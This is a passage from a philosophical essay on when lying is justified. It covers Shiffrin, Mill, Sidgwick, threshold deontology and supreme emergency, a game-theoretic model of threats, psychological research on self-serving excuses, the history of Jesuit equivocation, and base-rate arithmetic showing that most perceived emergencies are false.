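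The restriction to "that information" is more surprising. Shiffrin thinks the householder may speak falsely about where the fugitive is, but not about the penalty for murder, even if a lie about the penalty would make the murderer give up. Simpson reports that Shiffrin also forbids volunteering an elaborate fiction, or skilfully pretending to help the murderer while secretly working against him. According to Mahon, she condemns police negotiators who mislead a hostage-taker about whether they have met his demands.

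Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, says she isn't claiming that the murderer has forfeited his right to the truth. Nobody has a right to all of another person's thoughts, and that alone doesn't entitle people to lie about them. The fugitive's hiding place is different because revealing it would make the householder complicit in the murder. She couldn't ethically reveal it, so nobody should presume that she is telling the truth about it. This is close to Johnson's point about betraying a man, and it supplies the reason Constant lacked. It also explains why the nosy neighbour is different, since telling him what is in the cellar would usually be harmless.

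The penalty for murder is different, because she could tell the murderer about it without helping him. Shiffrin is especially strict about information that bears on how he could make amends. He can still act morally, and he deserves respect for that capacity even while he is misusing it. Most wrongdoers also need other people's help to return to a decent life, and they can't rely on it if anyone may deceive them for their own good. Simpson quotes her as saying that "we must preserve an exit" through which people can negotiate an end to a conflict. Similarly, the law of war allows soldiers to use camouflage and decoys, but forbids them to raise a white flag and then shoot the enemies who come out to accept their surrender.

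Kate Greasley and Christopher Mills both asked Shiffrin why a murderer who ignores his own duties should still benefit from other people's. She replied that truthfulness isn't a resource to withhold from people who don't cooperate, and that cutting off moral relations with wrongdoers is "an unconscionable remedy". Mills had suggested that lying to such a person could help bring him back into the moral community. Shiffrin doubts it, and she is probably right that few people reform because someone has deceived them. But the householder is lying to save a man's life, not to reform the murderer. If the man dies, the murderer also loses the chance to make amends to him.

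Simpson replies, as he does about coerced promises, that an emergency can outweigh the reason for honesty, and that people who can recover from murder can recover from a trick. Shiffrin could answer that her objection is to the liar's motive and doesn't depend on predicting what tricks will do. She objects to the motive because if everybody knew that speakers acted on such motives, nobody would have good reason to trust them, whether or not anyone discovered a particular lie. This answers a critic who says that most lies go undetected, but it works less well against Simpson, because the motive "I will trick people only to stop them from committing murder" gives almost everyone good reason to go on trusting the speaker.

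The Colombian soldiers who posed as aid workers to free the FARC's hostages did what Shiffrin seems to forbid, but it is hard to believe they should have left the hostages in the jungle instead. Shiffrin's concern to protect a way out of the conflict does explain why it was wrong to use the Red Cross emblem, which works rather like a white flag. *Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions* (2019) questions whether suspended contexts are the right way to think about institutions, and doubts that insincere methods necessarily undermine the police's work of finding things out. Negotiators are a harder case than soldiers in disguise, because they offer the hostage-taker a way to end the siege, which is the exit Shiffrin wants to protect.

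### Four things the householder might say

Suppose the men ask whether the fugitive is in the house, and the householder says "No". Constant, Grotius, MacIntyre, Shiffrin and Simpson would all permit this. Kant in 1797 and the essay in Public Discourse would not.

One of the men then points to a second coat by the door. She says it belongs to her brother, who works at the mill and will be home at six. She has no brother. Constant and Grotius would not object to the story. MacIntyre allows it if her "no" would fail without it. Shiffrin's position is less clear, because a true answer about the coat would give the fugitive away as surely as a true answer about the cellar, but the mill and the six o'clock return begin to look like an elaborate fiction. A frightened woman who has to answer three questions in a row will produce a story even if she doesn't want to. If she may deny that he is there,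 she should also be allowed the falsehoods that keep the denial believable.

If the men tell her to swear that her lie is true, Grotius would forbid it. Shiffrin apparently would too, since Mahon reports that she thinks it wrong to promise a murderer the truth and then lie to him. Constant and MacIntyre make no special provision for oaths. A believer may feel that she owes God the truth whatever the men have done, and Grotius gives her a reason to refuse. For anyone else, the rule against swearing falsely is hard to defend in this case, because refusing to swear would reveal as much to the men as refusing to answer, and they are forcing the oath from her in the same way as the answer. It would be different if she offered to swear before anyone had asked.

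Finally, she tells them that she has always hated the fugitive and will send word if he comes back. Constant would allow this. Grotius would let her pretend to hate the fugitive, but he forbids false promises, even to enemies. MacIntyre would ask whether anything less would have got rid of the men. Shiffrin would forbid it, because the householder is posing as their ally.

Shiffrin's reason doesn't fit this case very well. The householder is falsely offering to help with a murder, and a man who discovers the lie hasn't lost any route back to decent life. If she had instead asked the men to leave their guns outside and come in to talk, while her neighbours waited in the kitchen to shoot them, she would have been using an offer of peace to attack them.

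## How much must be at stake, and what an exception teaches adversaries

Many people side with the householder because they think saving a life matters more than telling the truth, not because they have a theory about what a murderer is owed. On their view, a lie is allowed once it prevents a large enough harm, but it is hard to say how large.

In "What Utilitarianism Is", the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill sets out a very strong rule against lying. He argues that a convenient lie dulls the liar's own feeling for the truth and weakens people's trust in each other's word, which he thinks all social well-being depends on. But he says every moralist admits exceptions. The main one is keeping a fact from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when this would save a person from "great and unmerited evil" and only a denial will keep the fact hidden.

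Mill's exception requires the evil avoided to be unmerited as well as great. An embezzler who lies to the auditors may be avoiding a great evil, but he hardly meets the other condition. Mill also thinks the case is stronger when the lie protects someone other than the liar. And because the lie has to be a way of withholding something, his exception covers the householder's "no" but not her signature on the men's false paper, because signing it hides nothing from them.

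Mill wanted people to recognise the exception and define its limits, so that it wouldn't spread beyond the need, but he never said what counts as a "great" evil. To critics who said that nobody has time to calculate consequences before acting, he replied that people have had all of history to do it. His reply fits the case of the householder, who has a few seconds and needs an answer she settled on long ago.

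In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick looked for a self-evident principle to determine when people need not be candid, and found none. He thought it would be strange if we could kill to defend ourselves but not lie when lying would protect us better. Elsewhere in the book, he says that ordinary opinion doesn't clearly condemn untruths told to robbers, or to people who ask what they have no right to know when a refusal would give the secret away. But if lies for a good purpose are allowed at all, he saw no way to limit them except by weighing what each deception gains against the damage to mutual confidence.

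This comparison is biased towards lying, though, because the liar can easily see the gain, while the damage to confidence is spread thinly over strangers and seems almost nil if nobody discovers the lie. Sidgwick even allowed that a person may sometimes act on a policy that would be disastrous if everyone followed it, provided he knows that others don't follow it and has good reason to think his act won't encourage them to, but an embezzler who covers his tracks well can claim both.

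### A duty that holds up to a point

Some philosophers want a firmer rule than Sidgwick's but a less absolute one than Kant's. They think certain acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless the harm of refusing is terrible enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls this view threshold deontology. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two others but permit it to save a thousand.

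The threshold can be the same for every duty, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. A rising threshold suits lying much better. Falsely answering "no" to armed men is a small wrong, if it is one at all, so saving a single life is more than enough to justify it, while perjury that may hang somebody needs much more.

Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports Larry Alexander's objection that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". If a thousand lives are enough, why aren't nine hundred? Alexander also points out that thresholds give odd results in cases that fall just short of them. If a rescuer is one life short, it seems he could drag one more person into danger and then do the forbidden thing to save everyone. Likewise, if lying were permitted only when at least five lives were at stake, a householder with four fugitives in her cellar could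 fetch a fifth from the woods and then lie for all of them.

The complaint that any exact number is arbitrary is not very serious. The voting age is somewhat arbitrary too, but small children are still clearly too young to vote. A person can be sure that saving a life justifies a lie and avoiding an awkward dinner doesn't, without knowing whether avoiding a night in jail does. But someone who wants to lie will tend to place his own case on the side of the unclear area where lying is allowed. The trick with the fifth fugitive is a good reason not to set the threshold by number of lives, and it doesn't work if one life is enough.

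Korsgaard's complaint, that appealing to "very bad" consequences leads back to ordinary weighing, is harder to escape. A threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong may give the same verdict in every case as a theory that adds up consequences and gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongdoing. Korsgaard takes her remedy from Rawls, who asks what sort of harm is involved before he asks how much. In his theory, no amount of inefficiency justifies restricting equal liberty. A society may restrict it only when conditions are so bad that liberty would mean nothing in practice.

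The same can be done for lying. If the exception covers only lies told to avoid helping to kill, maim or enslave someone, a bank can't qualify for it, however much money it stands to lose. People would still have to judge which cases fit the description, but they would have less room to talk themselves into an exception.

### Supreme emergency

The best-developed account of such an exception comes from the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues that a country in a "supreme emergency" may break even the rule against deliberately killing civilians. The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". His main example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when it had few ways of striking at Nazi Germany except by bombing German cities. He hesitantly accepts the bombing of that period, but not the heaviest raids, which came years later, when Britain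 had powerful allies and was no longer in danger of defeat.

Each requirement excludes cases that the other would allow. An embezzler with auditors in the next room faces imminent trouble, but nothing horrifying. A man who thinks his country may slide into tyranny over the next twenty years fears something horrifying, but he has time to try honest means.

Requiring imminent danger is too strict if it means that harm must be about to happen. The Dutch housewife who passed off her Jewish neighbour's child as her own was in no immediate danger on most days of the occupation, but she could hardly have told the truth on those days either. Walzer's test for when a state may attack first works better. He asks whether the enemy plainly intends to do harm and is actively preparing to, and whether waiting would greatly increase the risk. Boasts and insults don't count. In the occupied Netherlands,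 all three conditions held every day for years, and other people could see that they did.

Walzer's other requirement is much too strict for lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes his later view that nothing less than "communal death" is enough. The murder of one fugitive doesn't threaten a community with death, so a householder who followed Walzer would have to give up the man in her cellar. Walzer was asking what could justify burning families in their homes, which needs a far stronger justification than lying to killers. Pace's threshold has a similar fault. He imagines a powerful entity threatening "you and everything you care about", but if the man in the cellar is a stranger, the householder could give him up and lose nothing of her own.

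He also thinks that leaders who rightly break the rule are still guilty of breaking it. That seems true of leaders who bomb civilians, and perhaps of a perjurer who harms an innocent defendant to save her own child. But it would be odd for the householder to feel guilty towards the men at the door.

Both sides can also plead an emergency. Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether our enemies could use the idea too. In early 1945 German leaders could have said, with some truth, that their state was about to be destroyed. The men hunting the fugitive may sincerely believe that he is about to blow up a dam. If high stakes were all that mattered, they could lie to the householder as freely as she could lie to them. So the exception must also depend on who is doing wrong, in a way that outsiders can check.

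### What a threatener learns

Whether anyone comes to threaten the householder depends partly on what they expect her to do. All these accounts leave that out, because they start from the men's arrival and cover only what she may do next.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how a person can gain by being unable to give way. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, but makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. He now can't sensibly go higher, and once the seller knows this, she has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credit Schelling with first pointing out how much the ability to commit oneself matters.

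Being known to be unable to comply can protect people from threats. Schelling mentions trucks that carried signs saying the driver did not control the alarm and locks. A robber who read the sign had no reason to put a gun to the driver's head. Someone who is known never to sign a false statement is in much the same position.

A simple model shows when a demand for a lie is worth making. Let G be what the adversary gains if the victim signs, c the cost of making the threat, k the cost of carrying it out, and p the chance that the victim yields. He pays c either way, and he pays k only if she refuses. So the threat pays when

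pG > c + (1 − p)k, which is the same as p > (c + k) / (G + k).

To illustrate with invented numbers, let G = 10, c = 1 and k = 4. The adversary then gains from making the threat, on average, if p is above 5/14, or about 0.36. If half of all victims sign, he expects to gain 5 and lose 3. If only a fifth sign, he expects to gain 2 and lose 4.2, so he does better not to make the threat.

Usually the adversary can't tell in advance who will sign, so p is the share of the whole village that would. He gains by threatening everyone, including those who would rather die, if 40% of the villagers would sign, but he leaves everyone alone if only 30% would. Each person willing to sign therefore puts the neighbours in slightly more danger. But one refusal in a large village barely changes p, and the woman who refuses suffers all the harm from it while everyone shares the benefit. She protects herself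 only if the adversary knows that she in particular would refuse.

In the model, a high threshold can also encourage severe threats. Suppose the villagers announce that they won't sign to avoid a beating but will sign to save a life. Say that 10% would give way to the threat of a beating and 90% to the threat of death, and that the adversary loses 8 by killing someone and 4 by beating someone. On average, he then loses 3.6 by threatening a beating and gains 7.2 by threatening death. The villagers' policy protects them from petty bullies but shows a serious one which threat to make. Schelling remarks in a footnote that no threat is too large to deter someone who believes it, since a threat that succeeds is never carried out. This counts heavily against Pace's first condition, which permits a demanded lie precisely when the force behind the demand is extreme.

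English judges have had the same worry about duress. In 1975 the House of Lords heard the case of a man whom IRA gunmen had ordered to drive them to a killing. Lord Simon, dissenting, warned against giving a "charter for terrorists, gang-leaders and kidnappers". His worry was reasonable, but the law probably affects p less than he feared, because a girl who expects men to cut her up that evening is not thinking much about whether a court will later convict her of perjury.

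It may be easier to reduce G, the adversary's gain, than to make frightened people braver. When Major General Woodward announced that the confession he was about to sign was false, he made it less useful to North Korea. The United Nations Convention against Torture requires courts to exclude statements obtained by torture, except as evidence against the torturer. If measures like these cut the adversary's gain from 10 to 3, he needs about 71% of his victims to yield for his threats to be worthwhile. This approach requires no heroism, but it doesn't help where the adversary runs the courts.

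### Being known to lie to pursuers

If the men want to know where the fugitive is, the householder who tells the truth gives them what they came for. In the model, p is now the chance of an honest answer, and k is what the men lose by acting on a false answer, such as an afternoon spent searching the wrong valley. A policy of lying to pursuers lowers p, just as a policy of refusing to sign lowers it when they want a false statement.

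Some people argued that if everyone knew lies were justified in certain circumstances, the lies would stop working, so no moralist could allow them. Sidgwick answered that we should sometimes be glad if people stopped believing each other. Secrets are much safer if everyone expects lies in reply to questions that the questioner has no right to ask. He saw no reason to preserve "the security which rogues now derive from the veracity of honest men".

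In the district where one house in 100 hides a fugitive, if all the hiders refuse to answer and only 1% of innocent households do, the men need about two searches to find each fugitive. If the hiders all say "no" instead, the men need about 100, so a patrol that knows hiders will lie has little reason to ask.

Sidgwick adds that lies often still work even where everyone considers them legitimate. Jurors know that an advocate is paid to put his client's case, yet a skilful one can still convince them that he believes it. So the policy helps the householder, because men who haven't heard of it may believe her, and even those who know of it learn nothing from her.

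Korsgaard says in a note that a murderer who expects to be deceived will look for his victim some other way. He might bring dogs, pay informers or burn the village, and some of these would be worse than questioning people. He might also threaten to shoot anyone he catches lying. Some people hiding victims would then tell the truth, which would make it worthwhile for him to ask again.

The householder would be safest if she didn't know the answer. Schelling says that protection against extortion depends on being unwilling, unavailable or unable to negotiate. Wartime resistance groups applied the idea by telling each member as little as possible about the others. Ignorance isn't an option for a householder hiding a man in her own cellar, but it would protect the friend who brought him there, if the friend left before she chose the hiding place.

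The incentives therefore favour being known to refuse when an adversary demands a false statement, and being known to lie when he demands a truth that he will use to do serious wrong. Someone with a strict rule against lying already has the right reputation for the first kind of demand, but that reputation encourages the second kind, because the adversary can trust any answer he gets.

### Adversaries who don't learn

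The argument for refusing to sign assumes that the adversary would rather not carry out his threat, but some adversaries would rather carry it out. Suppose killing a refuser frightens the next village so much that the adversary gains 2 on balance, so k is −2. With c still at 1, he gains even if nobody ever signs. The Almohads seem to have been roughly this sort of adversary, since they wanted a realm without openly practising Jews, and each Jew who converted, left or died brought that closer. Refusing the formula would not have taught them to stop demanding it. The incentive argument therefore doesn't count against Maimonides' advice to say the words and live, at least where the words hurt nobody else.

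Schelling says that obstinacy must be visible before the adversary commits himself to a threat. If he commits himself anyway, both sides lose. Once the men have laid the paper on the table and cocked a gun, the householder's reputation has already failed to protect her. Refusing could still protect other people if the men's superiors keep count of who signs. But if nobody will ever hear that she refused, and the paper will do no harm, the incentive argument gives her no reason to die rather than sign.

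Some adversaries don't weigh the consequences of their actions. Schelling notes that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone too unintelligent to understand it, and a reputation for firmness has no effect on a man who is drunk, enraged or new to the district. A soldier with orders to collect fifty signatures isn't weighing consequences either, though the ministry that sent him may be. A policy of lying to pursuers is more reliable in this respect, because it doesn't depend on the adversary knowing about it and works best when he doesn't.

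The argument for refusing is weakest when the threat falls on someone else. If the men hold a gun to the householder's daughter and the householder refuses as a matter of policy, the girl may die so that strangers will face fewer threats in future. Her mother may accept that risk for herself, but it is hard to see what gives her the right to accept it for a child. If signing the paper would only humiliate the householder, she should sign it.

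But if the paper will hang the fugitive, signing it saves her daughter by giving up a man who has threatened nobody. His life then matters far more than discouraging such demands. The men can put her in the same position by forcing her to answer, if they have sworn to shoot the daughter of anyone they catch lying. Her policy of lying to pursuers was meant to protect the man in the cellar, and her daughter never agreed to it.

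## Why people see an emergency where there is none

A policy of lying to pursuers works well only for people who can tell a pursuer from an ordinary caller. The householder can, because the men at her door are armed and have said what they want. Most people who think they are in her position have much less evidence, and they usually want lying to be justified. Kant warned that everyone interprets necessity in his own way.

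Psychologists and economists have run hundreds of experiments on lying and on how self-interest affects judgement. None of the experiments described here tested lying under a real threat, because researchers aren't allowed to put volunteers in serious danger. The volunteers mostly stood to gain a few dollars, and telling the truth did them no serious harm. So the experiments can show how people find excuses, but they provide little evidence of how well frightened people judge danger.

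### How an ordinary problem becomes an emergency

Suppose the manager of a small care home is expecting an inspector, who will ask whether a nurse was on duty every night last month. On four nights there wasn't one. If she admits this, he will probably order her to fix the rota before he comes back in a few weeks, and the home's owners will blame her.

By the morning of the visit the manager may see things quite differently. She has been imagining the worst outcome, in which he closes the home and some of the frailer residents die after a hurried move. That could happen, but it isn't likely. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) explains how people with ordinary moral standards come to do things those standards forbid. Bandura writes mostly about violence, but much of his account fits lying too. He says that judgements of how serious a threat is are highly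 subjective, and that people who already favour a violent response often judge the threat to be graver. The manager already favours saying "yes, every night", so she may overestimate the threat in the same way.

A vivid comparison can make this worse. Bandura cites a 1981 experiment by Thomas Gilovich, in which people wanted the United States to intervene more forcefully in a foreign crisis when the description likened it to Munich than when it likened it to Vietnam. The story of the murderer at the door may have a similar effect, making someone who thinks of an inspector as the Gestapo more willing to lie to him.

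The inspector also starts to look like an enemy. The manager remembers the curt email he sent in March, but not his two letters that she left unanswered. Bandura points out that in a quarrel each side keeps reacting to the other, so either can treat a defensive act by its opponent as the start of the quarrel.

Suspicion may even change how the other person behaves. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment by Saul Kassin and two colleagues in which volunteers playing detectives questioned other volunteers about a mock theft of $100. The researchers told some detectives that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. People who later heard recordings thought the suspects sounded more defensive if the detective had expected guilt. They judged 40% of those suspects guilty, compared with 30% of the others, though a gap that size could be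 chance. A manager who greets the inspector as an enemy may likewise make him colder, then take his coldness as proof of hostility.

Meanwhile she stops considering the honest options. She could show him next month's rota, ask for time to hire someone, or say she wants advice before answering. In Bandura's account, people building a justification for violence judge peaceful options ineffective, and then no longer have to think about them. The manager can dismiss all her honest options the same way, by telling herself "he'd only close us down".

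Finally, she leaves her own interest out of the story. She is afraid of losing her job, but she tells herself that she is protecting the residents. She is fond of them, so this isn't hard to believe. Bandura says that giving harmful conduct a high moral purpose can remove people's guilt and even make them proud of it. They can also see it as something that circumstances forced on them, and call it by a gentler name, as when lies became "a different version of the facts" in the Watergate hearings.

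When the inspector rings the bell, the manager believes that the stakes are enormous, that the inspector means harm, that only a lie will work, and that she is lying for other people's sake. These are roughly the conditions under which careful philosophers allow a lie, but she has accepted them without checking whether they are true.

Bandura's account is more convincing as a catalogue of excuses than as a theory of what causes wrongdoing, since people also make excuses after the event. He doesn't claim that the excuses arrive in this order, and some of his best-known evidence comes from studies that later researchers have criticised heavily. But his description of how people start with small wrongs and feel less discomfort each time seems true to life. If the manager's lie works, she will probably need less of an emergency to justify lying before the next inspection.

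### An excuse within reach

An experiment with dice shows how little excuse people need to lie. In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) asked people to roll a die under a cup, where only they could see it, and paid them according to the number they reported. In one version, people rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll was meant to count.

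If people honestly reported a single die roll, the average would be 3.5 and about 17% of reports would be sixes. If they all reported the best of three rolls, the average would be nearly 5 and 42% would be sixes. The actual reports resembled the best of three. People lied less when they could see only one roll. Seeing a better number on a later roll also made people consider it less unethical to report that number.

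Anyone could have claimed a six after one roll without being caught, so the extra rolls gave people no new opportunity to lie. They did give people a very weak excuse, which was that they really had rolled the number, though not at the right time. The care-home manager has a similar excuse if a nurse was on call at home on the four nights. Bassarak et al. (2017) point out that the original participants both rolled the extra numbers and saw them, so it was unclear whether the rolling or the seeing supplied the excuse.

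Some research on dishonesty has itself been dishonest, so it is sensible to compare any single result with the large reviews. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a famous paper on honesty pledges in 2021, and *Psychological Science* retracted two more papers in 2023, all three over unreliable data.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people lie surprisingly little. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have earned by lying. The results best fit the explanation that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

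Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig reviewed 565 experiments in *The Truth About Lies* (2019) and estimated that about half the participants lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. Most liars didn't take everything they could. If a die paid a dollar for each point, the average claim would be about $4.24, compared with $3.50 if everyone had been honest and $6 if everyone had claimed the maximum. Students made 63% of the choices, and Gerlach and colleagues found signs that journals had published a skewed selection of results.

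The share of liars is less certain than it looks. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, checked some of the studies that the review had recorded as showing that everybody lied. In one, the figure covered only people who had chosen a game in which they could cheat over a better-paid game in which they couldn't. In another, it depended on the lowest score, which only about four people out of 60 would have reported if everyone had been honest. Gerlach and colleagues accepted several of the criticisms, and their corrected estimates were 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips. But the coin-flip average includes 48 entries from one project that offered people a chocolate, so it doesn't measure how often people lie when something important is at stake.

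The reviews show that many people stay honest even when nobody could catch them, which helps explain why excuses matter. Someone who didn't care about honesty would report a six every time and wouldn't need a second roll to justify it. People need a justification when they want to think of themselves as honest, and a person with a strict rule against lying wants this more than most.

Helping someone else is an especially convenient justification for lying. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis covering 10,923 participants, looked at tasks in which people could lie together for money, and found that they lied more when the lie hurt no third party. It proposes that concern for one's partner helps drive this kind of lying, along with the wish to look honest. The partner's gain is a real benefit, just as the care-home residents' safety is, but in these tasks the liar is paid too.

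Other people will often accept such a reason. In *Community Standards of Deception* (2022), Emma Levine collected everyday cases in which people think deception is ethical and tested her explanation of them in experiments. She found that people approve of deception when they think it prevents unnecessary harm, meaning that the truth would hurt the listener without doing enough good to make up for it. They might approve of lying to someone who is dying, for instance, or of hiding bad news until after a wedding. People also said they would want to be deceived in such cases, so they weren't just excusing their own lies.

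These cases involve no adversary, so most people already accept a much wider exception than the householder's. Someone used to lying to spare friends "unnecessary harm" may find it natural to lie to spare a care home an unnecessary closure. But Levine's standard concerns harm to the person who hears the lie. The inspector doesn't need protecting from the rota, and he would hardly agree that the information in it is useless.

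### Taking a side before reading the evidence

The manager knew which side she was on before she thought about what would be fair. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested how much difference this makes. They gave 94 pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both students in a pair knew they had read the same pages. Each guessed the judge's award and named a fair settlement. The pair then bargained for up to half an hour over real money, with every $10,000 in the case worth a dollar, and delays cost both sides "legal fees".

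Half the pairs learned who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver before they read the testimony. In these pairs, the motorcyclists' guesses of what the judge would award were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their roles only after reading the testimony and making their guesses. Their gap was about $7,000, and only 6% failed to settle.

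The students seem to have believed their own guesses, since they got a bonus for coming within $5,000 of the judge's award. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely similar results. Stark and Milyavsky, in *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, report that earlier research found self-serving judgements of fairness among lawyers as well as law students.

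Telling people to be fair doesn't remove the bias. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a study by Dan Simon and colleagues in which participants investigated a university cheating case, some for the university and some for the accused student. The researchers told them all to be objective, but their judgements still leaned towards the side they worked for.

More information may not help either. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators who received background information about a dispute became more biased, presumably because they had more facts to choose from. Strikes in these experiments lasted longer when the two sides were more biased. The care-home manager knows so much about her residents, budget and inspector that she can find support for almost any conclusion.

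But people can reduce the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) repeated the lawsuit experiment and asked some students to write down the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The students were inexperienced and the stakes were tiny, so this may not work as well for someone who fears losing her job. Still, the result suggests that much of the bias comes from overlooking facts people already have.

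### From hunted priests to office-seekers

English Catholics under Elizabeth I faced a real emergency. From 1585 a Jesuit could be executed as a traitor just for being in England, and anyone who sheltered him could be hanged. Officials questioned Catholics on oath about where the priests were, and refusing to answer would bring a search.

Some Jesuits taught English Catholics to equivocate. In the narrow sense this means using words with two meanings, but they also defended mental reservation, in which a speaker says something false aloud and silently adds words that make the whole thought true. At the Jesuit poet Robert Southwell's trial in 1595, a young woman testified that he had taught her to swear she had seen no priest, even if she had, while silently adding that she hadn't seen one with the intention of betraying him.

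Southwell defended himself with a version of the householder's case. He asked the attorney general, Edward Coke, to imagine that the French had invaded and the queen was hiding in a private house, and that only Coke knew where. He then asked whether Coke would refuse to swear that he didn't know, if refusing would give her away. It was a good question, but the court condemned Southwell and the state executed him.

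Henry Garnet, the head of the Jesuits in England, wrote a treatise defending the practice. He had to defend it again in 1606, after the government foiled the Gunpowder Plot to blow up Parliament. Garnet had learned of the plot through a confession and said he therefore could not reveal it. While he was held in the Tower of London, his jailers let him talk to another Jesuit through a hole in the wall and hid men to listen. He firmly denied that the conversation had taken place, then admitted it when he learned what they had heard. He was facing torture and death, so it is easy to sympathise, but the officials were investigating a planned massacre and could fairly say they had a right to the truth about it.

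On the continent, some writers allowed mental reservation for much smaller reasons. In the ninth of his *Provincial Letters* (1656), Blaise Pascal attacked the Spanish Jesuit Tomás Sánchez for teaching that a man may swear he has not done something he did, if he silently means that he didn't do it on a certain day, or before he was born. Sánchez thought this acceptable when it served the speaker's health, honour or property. The passage is genuine, though Pascal was writing for the Jesuits' enemies and chose the most damaging ones he could find.

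In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned a list of lax moral opinions, including several that permitted mental reservation, in which a speaker silently adds words that make a misleading statement true. According to one, a person had a just reason for doing this whenever it was necessary or useful for protecting body, honour or property, or for any other act of virtue. Under another, a man who had obtained a public office through a gift could swear the usual oath with a reservation, because he needn't confess a hidden crime. The pope didn't ban every kind of evasion, and Catholic theologians went on allowing reservations that a sensible listener could detect from the circumstances, such as a servant's saying that his master is "not at home".

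The English Jesuits borrowed a method that already had other uses. The Spanish canon lawyer Martín de Azpilcueta had defended mental reservation in 1584, and his leading example was a man questioned about words of marriage he had spoken insincerely. It is therefore too simple to say that an exception for hunted priests slowly grew into one for corrupt officials. But the history does show that requiring a "just cause" offers little protection, since respected scholars could count a man's property as one.

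Under the theory of mental reservation, speakers also didn't need an emergency to excuse them. If the words they added silently made a statement true, they weren't lying and had much less to justify. Bandura would call this a euphemism.

Honest Catholics suffered for it. After the plot, Parliament required them to swear allegiance to the king "without any equivocation or mental evasion or secret reservation whatsoever". Someone willing to use a secret reservation could still use one when swearing this oath, but a scrupulous Catholic who objected to parts of it had to refuse, and could lose his property and freedom.

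### Lying to one's own side

Even when an emergency is real, the lie can go to the wrong people. In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer was surprised to find so few cases of leaders lying to rival states. He concluded that leaders lie more often to their own publics. Governments distrust each other about security and check what they hear, so a lie to a rival seldom works, while citizens are more inclined to believe their own leaders.

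One of Mearsheimer's examples is Franklin Roosevelt's account of the USS *Greer*. In September 1941, when the United States was still neutral, Roosevelt told Americans that a German submarine had fired on this destroyer without warning. He didn't tell them that the *Greer* had been tracking the submarine and reporting its position to a British aircraft, which had dropped depth charges on it. Mearsheimer counts this as a lie, although part of it was omission. Roosevelt was right that Nazi Germany was extremely dangerous. But Germany already knew what had happened to its submarine, and he misled the voters who had to decide whether to risk a war.

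Mearsheimer's evidence is a collection of historical cases rather than a count of all lies. It omits undiscovered lies, and lies to rival states may stay secret for longer. Even so, his explanation is persuasive, and it applies to people with less power than presidents. Someone who believes that an enemy justifies his lies will often find it easier to lie to his own side, because friends and colleagues are trusting and close at hand, while an adversary is on guard and may be dangerous to deceive.

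### How often a perceived emergency is real

If real emergencies are rare, even a person with fairly good judgement will usually be wrong when she thinks she has found one. Suppose that one in 1,000 situations that tempt her to lie is a real emergency, and that she recognises 95% of the real ones but also mistakes 5% of the others for real. About 98% of the emergencies she sees will then be false. These figures are invented, but 5% is not a harsh estimate for someone judging her own case.

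Out of 100,000 tempting situations, 100 are real and she recognises 95 of them. Of the 99,900 that aren't real, she misjudges 4,995. She therefore perceives 5,090 emergencies, and only about 2% are real. As a formula, the share is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019.

Getting better at spotting real cases hardly helps. Even if she recognised all 100, still only about 2% of the emergencies she saw would be real. Cutting her false alarms from 5% to 0.1% of ordinary situations would leave about 100 false alarms and raise that share to about 49%. She would still be wrong about half the times she saw an emergency.

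Checking her own reasoning again may not help much, because she still has the wish that misled her the first time. If a second person made errors at the same rates as she does, but independently, about 27% of the cases they both accepted would be real, compared with 2% of those she accepted alone.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, she tells about 53 needless lies for each one that was needed. Saving a life would justify them if they were all as harmless as a false excuse for missing a dinner. But false emergencies tend to arise when someone has a lot to lose, so the needless lies are more likely to hide missing nurses or missing money.

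Stricter standards have drawbacks too. If they cut her false alarms to 0.1% but made her miss 20% of real cases instead of 5%, she would tell about 4,900 fewer needless lies but fail in 15 more real emergencies. If someone dies each time she fails, those 15 matter a great deal, and we can't tell from these numbers alone which standard is better. An absolute ban on lying would eliminate every needless lie, but it would also forbid the 95 lies she was right to tell.

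How often a perceived emergency is real also depends heavily on where a person lives. For someone hiding Jews in occupied Amsterdam, perhaps one in five situations that tempted her to lie was a real emergency. If she also recognised 95% of real emergencies and mistook 5% of the other situations for one, about 83% of the emergencies she perceived would have been real. The care-home manager could have equally good judgement and still be wrong nearly every time she perceived an emergency, because real ones are so rare in a care home.

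## An absolute rule, an unspoken exception or a declared one

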